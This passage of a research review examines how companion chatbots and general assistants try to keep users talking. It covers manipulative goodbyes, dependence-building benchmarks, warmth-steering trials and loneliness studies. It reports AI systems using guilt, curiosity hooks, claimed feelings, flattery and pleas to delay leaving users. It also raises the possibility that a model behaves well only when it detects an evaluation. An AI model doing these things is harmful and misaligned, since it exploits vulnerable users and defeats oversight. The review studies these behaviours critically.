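| Hint of something to miss | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 | 43 |
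| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 | 48 |
| Hurt at being left | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics prolonged the conversation. The hint, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", worked best by far, and its result is the source of the widely repeated claim that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times. That number refers to messages sent. People sent 0.23 messages after a friendly goodbye and 3.60 after the hint, an increase of more than 14 times the smaller figure. Time spent rose from 16 seconds to 98, an increase of only about five times.

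These multiples look dramatic because the baseline is close to zero. At least 77% of people who got a friendly goodbye sent nothing more. In absolute terms, the hint added 82 seconds to the conversation. The hint also practically required an answer, since Jessie didn't reveal the "one more thing" until the person wrote back. Replies to the hint averaged about five words, compared with ten after the line about restraint.

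Afterward, people rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity statistically explained part of the hint's effect on messages, words and time. With every tactic, anger explained part of the increase in messages and words but not in time, which suggests that annoyed people sent a retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase. The evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence that the replies prolong conversations, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings.

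Users' replies support the same reading. The researchers examined 250 conversations in which the user sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the user repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one offered to come back after 8 p.m. Another, told that the chatbot existed only for them, replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". An engagement metric based on messages would count that reply as a success.

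This comes close to exploitation as defined here, since use went up while enjoyment did not. But the participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they had decided to leave, and nobody asked them the next day whether they minded having stayed. Most probably did not regret staying for a minute and a half.

The experiment provides much less support for the idea that these tactics exploit attachment. Jessie's claim to exist solely for the user, the most direct appeal to attachment, held people for the shortest time. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked just as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while expected enjoyment stayed at about 57. Since the hint works this well on people who have barely met the chatbot, it relies on curiosity rather than a bond. Pleas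 might still work better on people who have grown attached, as De Freitas predicts.

### What do users think of them?

In the experiment on quitting, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an invented app called Companiona. Those who saw the chatbot restrain the user or act hurt were much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. Pressing the user for an answer also put people off. But hinting that the user would miss something, or suggesting that they were leaving too soon, had no detectable negative effect.

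These people were imagining an app they didn't use, and someone who loves her companion might find the same plea touching. Still, some participants in the first experiment reacted strongly without being asked. After one posted a screenshot on Reddit, others called their chatbots "clingy" and "possessive". One wrote that it reminded them of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide to prevent a breakup.

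In an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas said that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when a chatbot hints at something they will miss. The experiment suggests a slightly different explanation. Readers rated every tactic, including the hint, as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, so they seem to have noticed the manipulation but not minded it enough to consider quitting. Noticing may still offer some protection, because a 2026 summary by De Freitas and colleagues reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive manipulative intent.

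These results matter for any company that relies on retention to catch bad behavior. If such a company tested all five tactics and dropped any that made users want to quit, its chatbot would stop grabbing people or begging them to stay, and complaints would fall. But the chatbot would still use the hint, which prolongs conversations the most and does the company no measurable harm.

### Where do the tactics come from?

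The audit can't show whether someone designed these replies, the chatbots imitated them from fiction, or the apps learned them from engagement data. But on the whole, its figures provide some evidence against the last explanation.

Manipulative farewells may not come mainly from choosing replies that keep users writing. Chai has published how it chose replies by predicting whether the user would write again. If that kind of selection were the main cause, Chai should be among the worst offenders, but it had the lowest rate of the five apps with any manipulative farewells. An app that had learned from its users how to delay them should also favor the most effective tactic, the hint. The hint appeared in only 16% of manipulative replies, while the suggestion that the user was leaving too soon appeared in 34% and held people less than half as long.

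Both clues are weak. The researchers reached Chai through its API, which may select replies differently from the app, and Chai may have changed its methods since 2023. Regular users may also respond differently from paid volunteers. Pleading could work better than hinting on people who love their companions, and an app trained on those people could learn to plead.

A character that a user wrote as a possessive boyfriend may grab someone's arm simply because the role calls for it. But the researchers chose from popular characters, and a character may have become popular partly because its clinginess kept people talking.

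### General assistants

Most people who turn to AI for company use general-purpose assistants rather than companion apps. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had sought company, social contact or emotional support from AI in the previous year. Of that group, 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used AI designed for companionship. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) also notes that people use Claude and ChatGPT for therapeutic and social support, although neither was designed as a companion.

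The audit of goodbyes did not include these assistants. Researchers have mostly tested them for a wider range of behavior, often called "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that manipulate users. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026) examines how patterns known from other technology might carry over to chatbots. Its taxonomy includes data extraction and coercive monetization as well as emotional manipulation. Michal Luria, who co-wrote it, told Karpas that a dark pattern can be any interaction that nudges the user in a direction that prioritizes the company's interest. That is much broader than exploitation, because it includes nudges that fail or leave the user no worse off.

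*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 660 prompts written to provoke six dark patterns. In one pattern, which the paper calls "user retention", a chatbot tries to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is. This appeared in 77% of conversations on average, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Despite the pattern's name, the test didn't measure whether users stayed longer.

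In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) used 53 detailed Reddit posts about AI companionship to identify 31 signs of a growing bond, such as giving the chatbot a name or preferring it to people. They then had language models write 368 messages showing these signs. Another model judged separately whether each chatbot reply encouraged companionship, for instance by claiming feelings or prolonging the conversation, and whether it set limits, for instance by pointing the user toward other people or admitting it was a program.

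All four models tested encouraged companionship more than they set limits. Google's Gemma 3 encouraged it most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. When a user wrote that the chatbot was the only one who truly understood her, Gemma replied that this "really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)". Claude Sonnet 4 thanked her and encouraged her to nurture her human connections too.

How often chatbots set limits with vulnerable users appears to vary by developer rather than follow a general rule. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that chatbots set fewer limits when users are more vulnerable. Claude fits this pattern, since it was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users spoke of love or friendship but rarely set limits with users who described loneliness or depression. Phi-4 and OpenAI's o3-mini are exceptions, as they set limits with vulnerable users more often than the other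 two models.

The list may also include some behaviors that aren't bad. The benchmark counts follow-up questions as a retention strategy if they go beyond what the user needs to know, but a kind listener might ask a grieving person such questions.

### Are chatbots becoming more relationship-seeking?

*DarkBench* and *INTIMA* use different prompts and definitions, so comparing their results can't show a trend. Kirk and colleagues, who were preparing a trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behavior, which includes humor, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest in the user. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21).

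At that rate, a model released in late 2025 would score almost two points higher than one released in late 2023, a large change on a nine-point range. The researchers also compared these models with versions of Llama 3.1 70B that they had altered for the trial. On a scale from 0 (Llama's normal behavior) to 1 (the most relationship-seeking version), the median model from 2025 scored 0.28.

GPT-4.1 did all the scoring, and if it tends to wrongly score lively writing as personal interest, part of the rise reflects a change in style. The cause of the rise is also unclear. Training on user approval would produce it if people rate warmer replies higher, but so would a deliberate decision by companies to give assistants more personality because they had seen that people liked it.

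### How do current models behave?

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of recent models. It tests ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6, in conversations of up to six turns with simulated users. One part of the benchmark covers 12 undesirable behaviors related to emotional dependence, such as using pet names, claiming to have feelings for the user and asking for secrets. Each model had six conversations per behavior, three with a simulated teenager and three with a simulated adult.

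On average, the models avoided the undesirable behavior in only 35% of these conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, at 60%. The models did worst on messages that invite the user to continue or return, which they avoided in one conversation out of 60 (1.7%). They avoided pet names and endearments in 13% of conversations and excessive flattery in 37%.

A conversation with Gemini 3.7 Flash shows how a chatbot can yield to a user's pressure over several turns. A simulated user felt that her sister had not listened when she talked about her problems at work. She asked Gemini whether it understood her better than her sister did, and it first explained how an AI's responses differ from human understanding. When she pressed the comparison, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

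These failure rates are probably much higher than they would be in ordinary use. Each simulated user had private instructions to provoke the behavior and to change tactics if the model resisted, and one lapse in six turns was enough to fail. But provocation may not fully explain the high rates. In a small check across the benchmark, the instruction to provoke failures raised the failure rate only from 36% to 40%, a difference that could be due to chance.

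The benchmark's definitions may matter more. If an offer such as "I'm here if you want to talk more" counts as inviting the user to return, almost any courteous assistant will fail. In another part of the benchmark, all ten models failed every test of whether they intrude on users' planning, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to re-examine that result before blaming the models. The 1.7% figure warrants the same caution. Outside experts agreed with the automated judge in 83% of the cases they reviewed, but those cases covered only 18 of the benchmark's 809 measures.

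Comparisons between models are more informative, because every model faced the same scenarios and the same judge. In the wider category of social relationships, the worst model avoided 17% of harmful behaviors and the best avoided 83%, so developers can evidently do a lot to prevent these behaviors. The exact ranking is less certain, because Claude Sonnet 5, the best model on emotional dependence, also played the simulated users and may have an advantage in conversations with itself.

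Models may treat teenagers somewhat worse than adults in some ways. They were 20 percentage points less likely to give teenagers emotional support without also encouraging dependence, and 10 points more likely to claim personal thoughts or feelings about them. Each behavior was tested in 30 conversations per age group, so these gaps amount to six and three conversations. Across all 12 undesirable behaviors, the difference between teenagers and adults could easily be due to chance.

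Other recent benchmarks don't treat warmth itself as the problem. *CompanionBench*, for example, tries to distinguish real support from performed warmth. It describes a good companion as one that can recognize when to challenge a user and when not to rush to a solution. Models built for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom. So the warmest chatbot may not be the most supportive, and a company that chose a model by how absorbed users were could pick one of the worst.

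*EMPATH* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, includes a test for fostering dependency. It aims to examine the deployed product rather than the model alone, which is an advantage because a persona or hidden instructions can completely change how a model behaves. It uses GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only as illustrations and does not set out to rank them. *CogManip* (2026) scores 13 models on 15 manipulation strategies and also rates how well a simulated user keeps its independent judgment. That second rating comes closer to measuring whether manipulation works, but the simulated user is a language model, and its responses are a poor guide to what a lonely person would do.

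### Developers' own tests

OpenAI has tested for emotional reliance since 2025. In the test, described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, another model grades whether ChatGPT's replies follow the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. The August 15, 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant followed the rules in 50.7% of replies, and the version launched on October 3 did so in 97.6%. According to the GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI has since made this test part of its standard safety checks before release.

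Such a large and rapid drop is good evidence that a developer can change this behavior when it tries. It is weaker evidence that the problem is nearly solved, because OpenAI wrote the rules, chose the conversations and supplied the grader. OpenAI's mental health results from the same update show how much the evaluation method matters. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, the new model scores 92% on the automated test, but human experts found only 39% fewer undesired replies than from GPT-4o.

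OpenAI's later models did much worse on ImpactBench. GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna each avoided dependence-building behavior in under 60% of conversations, less often than Claude Sonnet 5. Both are newer than the model that scored 0.976, but the gap probably reflects very different thresholds in the two tests rather than lost progress at OpenAI. A pet name or an invitation to keep talking can make a conversation fail ImpactBench without counting as unhealthy dependence under OpenAI's rules. Anyone comparing chatbots therefore needs to know which threshold a score refers to.

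OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model responds more safely to challenging requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and keeps more consistent boundaries with users under 18. These claims are about safety in general, and a model could improve in both ways and still tell an adult user that it had missed her. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) warns in its alignment section that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. It also advises considering evidence that the model can be aware of being evaluated. A chatbot that recognized a test of emotional reliance could refer the simulated user to her friends but still encourage real users to keep chatting.

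## What does repeated use of a relationship-seeking chatbot do to people?

Tests with simulated users can show that a chatbot flirts or asks people to come back, but to learn how a month of this changes a person, researchers have to assign people to chatbots at random. If people choose for themselves, those who pick a warm chatbot may already differ in loneliness from those who pick a plain one. Kirk and colleagues used random assignment in 2025, in the trial for which they had scored 100 models for relationship-seeking behavior.

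### Setting a chatbot's warmth

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer before choosing the next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one of the layers:

*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

Here *h* is the model's own list, *v* is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. Kirk and colleagues trained *v* on almost 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with one that avoided any relationship. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the first reply more likely and the second less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. When λ is 0, the model (Llama 3.1 70B) behaves normally. At +1 it is warmest and most sociable, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

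The researchers steered the model instead of simply telling it to be warm, because users can talk a chatbot out of an instruction. In one check, simulated users asked the model to change its manner mid-conversation, for example "talk to me like we're close friends". Models following a written instruction shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The unsteered model also shifted easily, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison, which sets the two warm versions (λ of +0.5 and +1) against the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1).

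The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but some of the effects below may still come from the chatbot agreeing with people rather than befriending them.

### Four weeks of conversations

The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. They chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, roughly two to three hours in total. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session. In a separate study, another 1,506 people had a single session and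 answered questions again about a month later.

The table shows how much higher people scored with warm chatbots than with cold ones. All scales run from 0 to 100, and every difference except the one in helpfulness was statistically significant.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
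| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on it for advice and problems | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

In the first session, people rated warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but by the twentieth the lead was only 4 points. People grew bored with the warm chatbots, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, but slightly more of the change came from their growing appreciation of the cold ones, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session.

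This matters for training because companies often collect ratings after a single conversation, when warmth looks most attractive. If a company compared two versions on first impressions, it would see a large advantage for the warm one, but most of that advantage would be gone a month later.

Engagement, attachment and the desire for future companionship all peaked at a warmth (λ) of +0.5 and were lower at +1. With only five values tested, the true peak could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Still, the median model from 2025, at 0.28, may be close to that peak. If so, a company that tuned a chatbot for approval would probably stop well short of the possessive behavior of some companion apps.

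The topic of conversation mattered about as much as the chatbot's manner. Discussing personal matters rather than politics raised reliance by 8.6 points, over three times the effect of warmth, and raised the likelihood of seeking AI companionship by 7.5 points. Yet people found the personal conversations less helpful and, averaged over the month, no more engaging than political ones. A product could therefore increase reliance by steering people toward personal topics, even in a neutral tone. Memory had little effect, and people rated warm chatbots as more personalized even when the chatbots had no memory.

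Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots did not detectably improve people's emotional or social health compared with cold ones. They combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health (mainly depression, anxiety and general well-being) and one for social health (mainly loneliness and contact with others). Emotional health was about the same with warm and cold chatbots. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which is good evidence against any sizable average benefit or harm from warmth over a month. For social health, the interval was −0.02 to +0.10.

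Warm chatbots improved people's mood slightly right after a conversation, though this effect also shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics, a real but very small difference. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations took the place of something more useful rather than doing direct harm, because after a month, people who had discussed politics daily had better emotional health than the single-session group, while those who had discussed personal matters had about the same. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-session study. Those willing to chat with an AI every weekday may have differed from the start, so the comparison cannot establish why personal conversations did worse.

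### Wanting more while liking less

Kirk and colleagues interpret the results as an early sign that participants' desire to use the chatbots no longer matched how much they liked them. Participants liked the warm chatbots less as the month went on, but felt sadder at the end of each week's conversations. This sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all the chatbots, and slightly faster with warmer ones.

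However, sadness is an odd measure of wanting, since someone can be sad that a vacation is over without any urge to book another. The TikTok study measured wanting by the effort people would make, but participants in this trial were paid to chat, so we can't tell how often they would have opened the chatbot on their own. Their stated intention to seek AI companionship is a better measure, though people often misjudge what they will do.

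A bigger problem is that most of the increase came in the final week, when the statement people were rating took on a different meaning. Each Friday, they rated "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". On the first three Fridays this meant a weekend without the chatbot, but on the last it meant losing the chatbot for good. A person whose attachment had not changed since the first week could reasonably have given a higher rating on the last day. This objection doesn't apply to the 6-point difference between warm and cold chatbots, because both groups faced the same ending. But it greatly weakens the claim that attachment grew steadily while liking declined.

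The trial included one test of behavior. At the end, the researchers told people that the servers would shut down and let them either finish at once or stay to say goodbye for no extra pay. Of those who had chatted for a month, 44% said goodbye. The odds were twice as high as after a single session, which implies that about 28% of the single-session group said goodbye. The two studies recruited their participants separately, so repeated use may not explain the whole difference.

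In the month-long study, people said goodbye most often to moderately warm chatbots. But they also often said goodbye to the coldest one, and the average difference between warm and cold chatbots was not statistically significant. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 16% felt more negative toward it afterward, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other chatbots. Some of them may have been hoping for a kind reply.

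Kirk and colleagues also looked at each person's trend over the month. For 23% of participants, sadness at the end of the week rose while liking for the chatbot fell, a pattern they called a signal of "dependency formation". Both measures rose for 45% and fell for 18%, while the remaining 14% came to like the chatbot more and felt less sad.

The 23% figure counts everyone whose sadness rose and whose liking fell, however small the changes. Someone whose sadness rose by two points and whose liking fell by one would count the same as someone in real trouble. Sadness rose for 68% of people, and liking fell for 41%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of people would show both (0.68 × 0.41). The actual group was smaller, so wanting and liking tended to move together. The group's existence is therefore not evidence of a special process that separates wanting from liking.

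Comparing randomized groups is more informative. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person shows the pattern, or roughly 25% compared with 21%. The estimate rises to one more person in every 11 when warm chatbots discussing personal matters are compared with cold ones discussing politics.

The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only an increase. The result for warmth alone had a *p*-value of 0.025, which a two-sided test would roughly double to 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The data are therefore compatible with anything from almost no extra cases to about one in every 12 people. The evidence is stronger for warm chatbots and personal topics together, with a one-sided *p*-value of 0.002.

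Even a solid increase in the "dependency" group would not show that warmth made people want the chatbot more. Warm chatbots started with higher ratings and lost their novelty, so liking would fall among more of their users. Sadness was rising for most people anyway, so some of those users would join the group without wanting the chatbot more than before. "Harm" is also a strong word for this pattern, although it is part of the statistic's name, "number needed to harm".

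The trial provides strong evidence that a chatbot's manner can make ordinary people more attached to it and more interested in AI companionship, without improving their health. Its evidence of anything like addiction is much weaker. It is also unclear whether the warm chatbots exploited people, because 93% of participants said they had enjoyed the study, and many might approve of a pleasant conversation even if it did nothing for their health.

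### Time spent with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the other large trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice).

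People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for how they were at the start. This result attracted the most concern, but participants chose how long to chat beyond the required minimum, and someone going through a bad month may both chat more and see friends less. Testing the effect of time would require randomly assigning people to different amounts, such as five minutes or an hour a day.

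The trial randomized the voices. After adjustment for time spent chatting, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But this adjustment undoes some of the benefit of randomizing. The engaging voice led people to chat for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. If longer use does harm, comparing people who chatted for equally long leaves out any harm the voice causes by getting people to chat longer.

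The comparison also did not isolate the effect of warmth. Automated classifiers labeled 47% of messages in the text version as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. Text users disclosed more about themselves, perhaps because people can type in private. A chatbot that sounds more human will not necessarily draw people into a more emotional relationship.

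On average, participants were both less lonely and less sociable after four weeks. Every group used ChatGPT, so a holiday or a change of season could explain both changes. Also, only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the trial, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025).

Participants used ChatGPT for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, though one averaged almost 28. The tenths of the sample that used it most showed significant increases in dependence and declines in contact with others. The most common setup in the top tenth was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic, which is probably closest to how people use voice chatbots at home.

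Phang and colleagues found a similar concentration among ordinary ChatGPT users. They followed about 6,000 people who, on at least one day, had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of its advanced voice mode, and used classifiers to search their conversations for behaviors such as seeking support or expressing affection. Even in this group, most people almost never showed most of these behaviors. But the top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

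Over three months, these signs mostly stayed level or became less common, but a small minority of users showed them more and more often. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT's behavior or events in these people's lives caused the increase. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users at the time, so even a problem affecting one in a thousand would have affected 400,000 people.

### Does a chatbot relieve loneliness?

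Some experiments have found that companion chatbots relieve loneliness, at least briefly. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and colleagues, reports that talking to one helped about as much as talking to a person and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long study, people felt less lonely after each use. They also underestimated how much the chatbot would help.

A chatbot can relieve loneliness after each use without any lasting effect on it. Suppose someone's loneliness is 60 out of 100 each evening, falls to 50 after a chat and is back at 60 the next day. A researcher who measured it before and after every chat would find a reliable benefit, while one who measured it only at the start and end of the month would find no change. The user might still reasonably consider the app worth using every night.

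Longer trials have mostly found no lasting benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. The trial was small and could have missed modest effects.

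UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student either texted another new student, chatted with a supportive chatbot named Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Students were in a better mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but only those who texted another student became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by around 9%.

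Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words does not explain the result. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people also need to give support. A simpler possibility is that you might run into a fellow student on campus and sit together at lunch. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, notes that students have many chances to meet people and that a chatbot could help isolated older adults more.

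After the trial, students were more likely to keep texting each other, which was the more beneficial activity, than to keep chatting with Sam. This doesn't fit the idea that people generally prefer an easy chatbot to the effort of human company. But Sam was meant to be supportive, and a chatbot trained to maximize use might have kept more of them chatting.

Repeated use can also weaken people's preference for human advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people spent three weeks either discussing personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or without one. Participants generally preferred to seek advice from friends and family rather than AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one.

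Feeling understood by the AI statistically explained 59% of this shift, and finding the conversations helpful explained 48%. These percentages overlap, and the researchers did not randomize the feelings, so this is only suggestive evidence about the cause. The shift itself is experimental evidence that a chatbot's manner can affect how people regard it relative to other people, though people can become more inclined to ask a chatbot for advice without abandoning their friends.

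### Heavy users and people with few friends

Average effects in these trials may be poor estimates of the effect on someone who has talked to a companion for hours a day since last year. Researchers can't ethically assign people to use companions that heavily, so the evidence comes from surveys of people who already do.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 1,131 users of Character.AI. Fewer than 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but just over half described their chatbots in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". In the chats that 244 of them donated, more than 80% of sessions centered on seeking emotional and social support. The main reasons people give for using a chatbot therefore seem to leave out much of what they use it for.

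Intense use appeared to go with higher well-being before the researchers took people's circumstances into account. When they did, they found that intense users with few friends or relatives to confide in had lower well-being, especially if they had come for companionship. Users who were more willing to share sensitive personal information also had lower well-being, although such sharing is usually associated with higher well-being in human relationships.

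These results identify people who may need help, but don't show that the chatbot made them feel worse. Depressed people have more painful things to disclose, and people with few friends have fewer people to tell, so both groups may confide more in a chatbot. Diyi Yang, whose group ran the study, told Stanford HAI that people in many cases "feel more lonely engaging with AI", but a single survey can't show that anyone became lonelier.

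Other surveys don't agree on a single pattern. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no direct relationship between session length and loneliness. Scores for problematic use were highest in two groups, which it called "lonely moderate users" and "fulfilled dependent users". *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a study that linked attachment to a chatbot with both greater well-being and a less clear sense of self. A person can be content with a companion and still depend on it, which a single well-being score would not show.

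Two studies instead followed the same people for about a year. In one, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later tended to report more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but more use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The simpler reading of the broader measure is that loneliness leads people to chatbots, and the evidence that chatbots then deepen loneliness comes only from the single question.

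For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more heavily at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers conclude that AI companions may harm people by displacing human contact. The same group studied the same platform for the *Nature Human Behaviour* paper, so the two studies are not fully independent.

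More intense chatbot use is only weakly linked to lower well-being through less time with others. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity of use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of that time was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying these gives a drop in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations. The study measured time with others only in the second survey, so it can't show that chatbot use came first or rule out a common cause, such as a breakup.

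The 63% dropout rate adds uncertainty. People with lower well-being and less intense use were more likely to return, and the researchers could correct only for differences they had measured or modeled. Displacement is still more plausible for these users than for participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, whose ten minutes a day with a chatbot could hardly take much time from their social lives.

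Heavy use also seemed to come before companionship for some people. Those who used Character.AI more intensively at the start used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves a year later, even after adjustment for how much they did both at the start. Someone who arrives out of curiosity could gradually come to treat a character as a friend. A company that increased use by other means, such as better stories, might unintentionally increase attachment too.

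Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. Those who had used them intensively at the start were less likely to stop. After adjustment for intensity, neither using chatbots mainly for companionship nor confiding in them made a detectable difference.

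## What measurements would show that a system has learned to exploit its users?

Showing that a system has learned to exploit its users requires separate evidence for three claims: (1) the system behaves in a suspect way, such as pleading when people leave; (2) training or selection on an engagement metric caused the behavior; and (3) the behavior increases use through attachment or unpredictable reward, without giving people anything they would endorse on reflection. Most studies supply evidence for only one of these claims. The farewell audit found manipulative replies on five apps but could not show what caused them. Williams and colleagues traced harmful replies to training on feedback, but only with simulated users.

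Showing that a system has learned to exploit its users requires evidence both that it learned the behavior and that the behavior is exploitative. A companion chatbot may plead with users only because it was given a clingy persona. A chatbot that learned from engagement data to ask more questions may have become a better listener, which isn't exploitation.

### Hooks after goodbyes

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an engagement hook as any tactic that extends a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Some chatbots use hooks constantly, so a count of hooks after goodbyes means little on its own. People told Chen and Hiniker that their AI companions ended each turn with a follow-up question. When one man told his companion that its words had made him feel better, which was a natural place to stop, it asked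 whether the feeling was "a soft warmth, or just relief?"

The useful figure is therefore a difference:

excess at exit = *P*(hook | the user says goodbye) − *P*(hook | matched turn)

If an app uses hooks in 40% of its replies to goodbyes and 38% of its other replies, the excess is only 2 percentage points. An app with rates of 20% and 4% has an excess of 16 points, so goodbyes increase its use of hooks much more. The first app may still exploit people, but its hooks don't specifically target users who are leaving.

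The best comparison for a goodbye is a neutral message at the same point in the same conversation. Researchers can copy a chat and end one copy with "I think I'll log off now" and the other with a remark about dinner. Even then, some replies to goodbyes will look like attempts to keep the user engaged when they have innocent explanations. "Talk to you tomorrow" is ordinary courtesy, and a chatbot should try to delay someone who has just hinted at suicide. A user may also have asked the chatbot to play a possessive character.

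Testing how a system responds when users have to leave would help show whether it has learned to exploit them or is imitating a clingy character. For example, if a user writes that her battery is at 1%, pleading can't keep her for long. A system that had learned when pleading works should plead less in this case, while one imitating a clingy character would probably plead as usual. No published study appears to have tried this. Equal pleading wouldn't rule out learned exploitation, though, because the system might have learned a simpler rule that ignores whether the user can stay.

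Errors by the judge, usually another language model, matter most when hooks are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of hooks and wrongly flags 3% of clean replies. An app that uses hooks in 1% of its replies will appear to use them in 3.9%, and about three-quarters of the flagged replies will be clean. Human judges would not necessarily do much better. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* compared a model's labels with the researchers' own on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.57 between the model and the researchers, and 0.61 among the researchers themselves.

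### Withholding warmth or good items

A system could also exploit people by saving its best material for the moment they are about to leave. For a feed, the withholding gap at step *t* is

*g* = *b* − *s*

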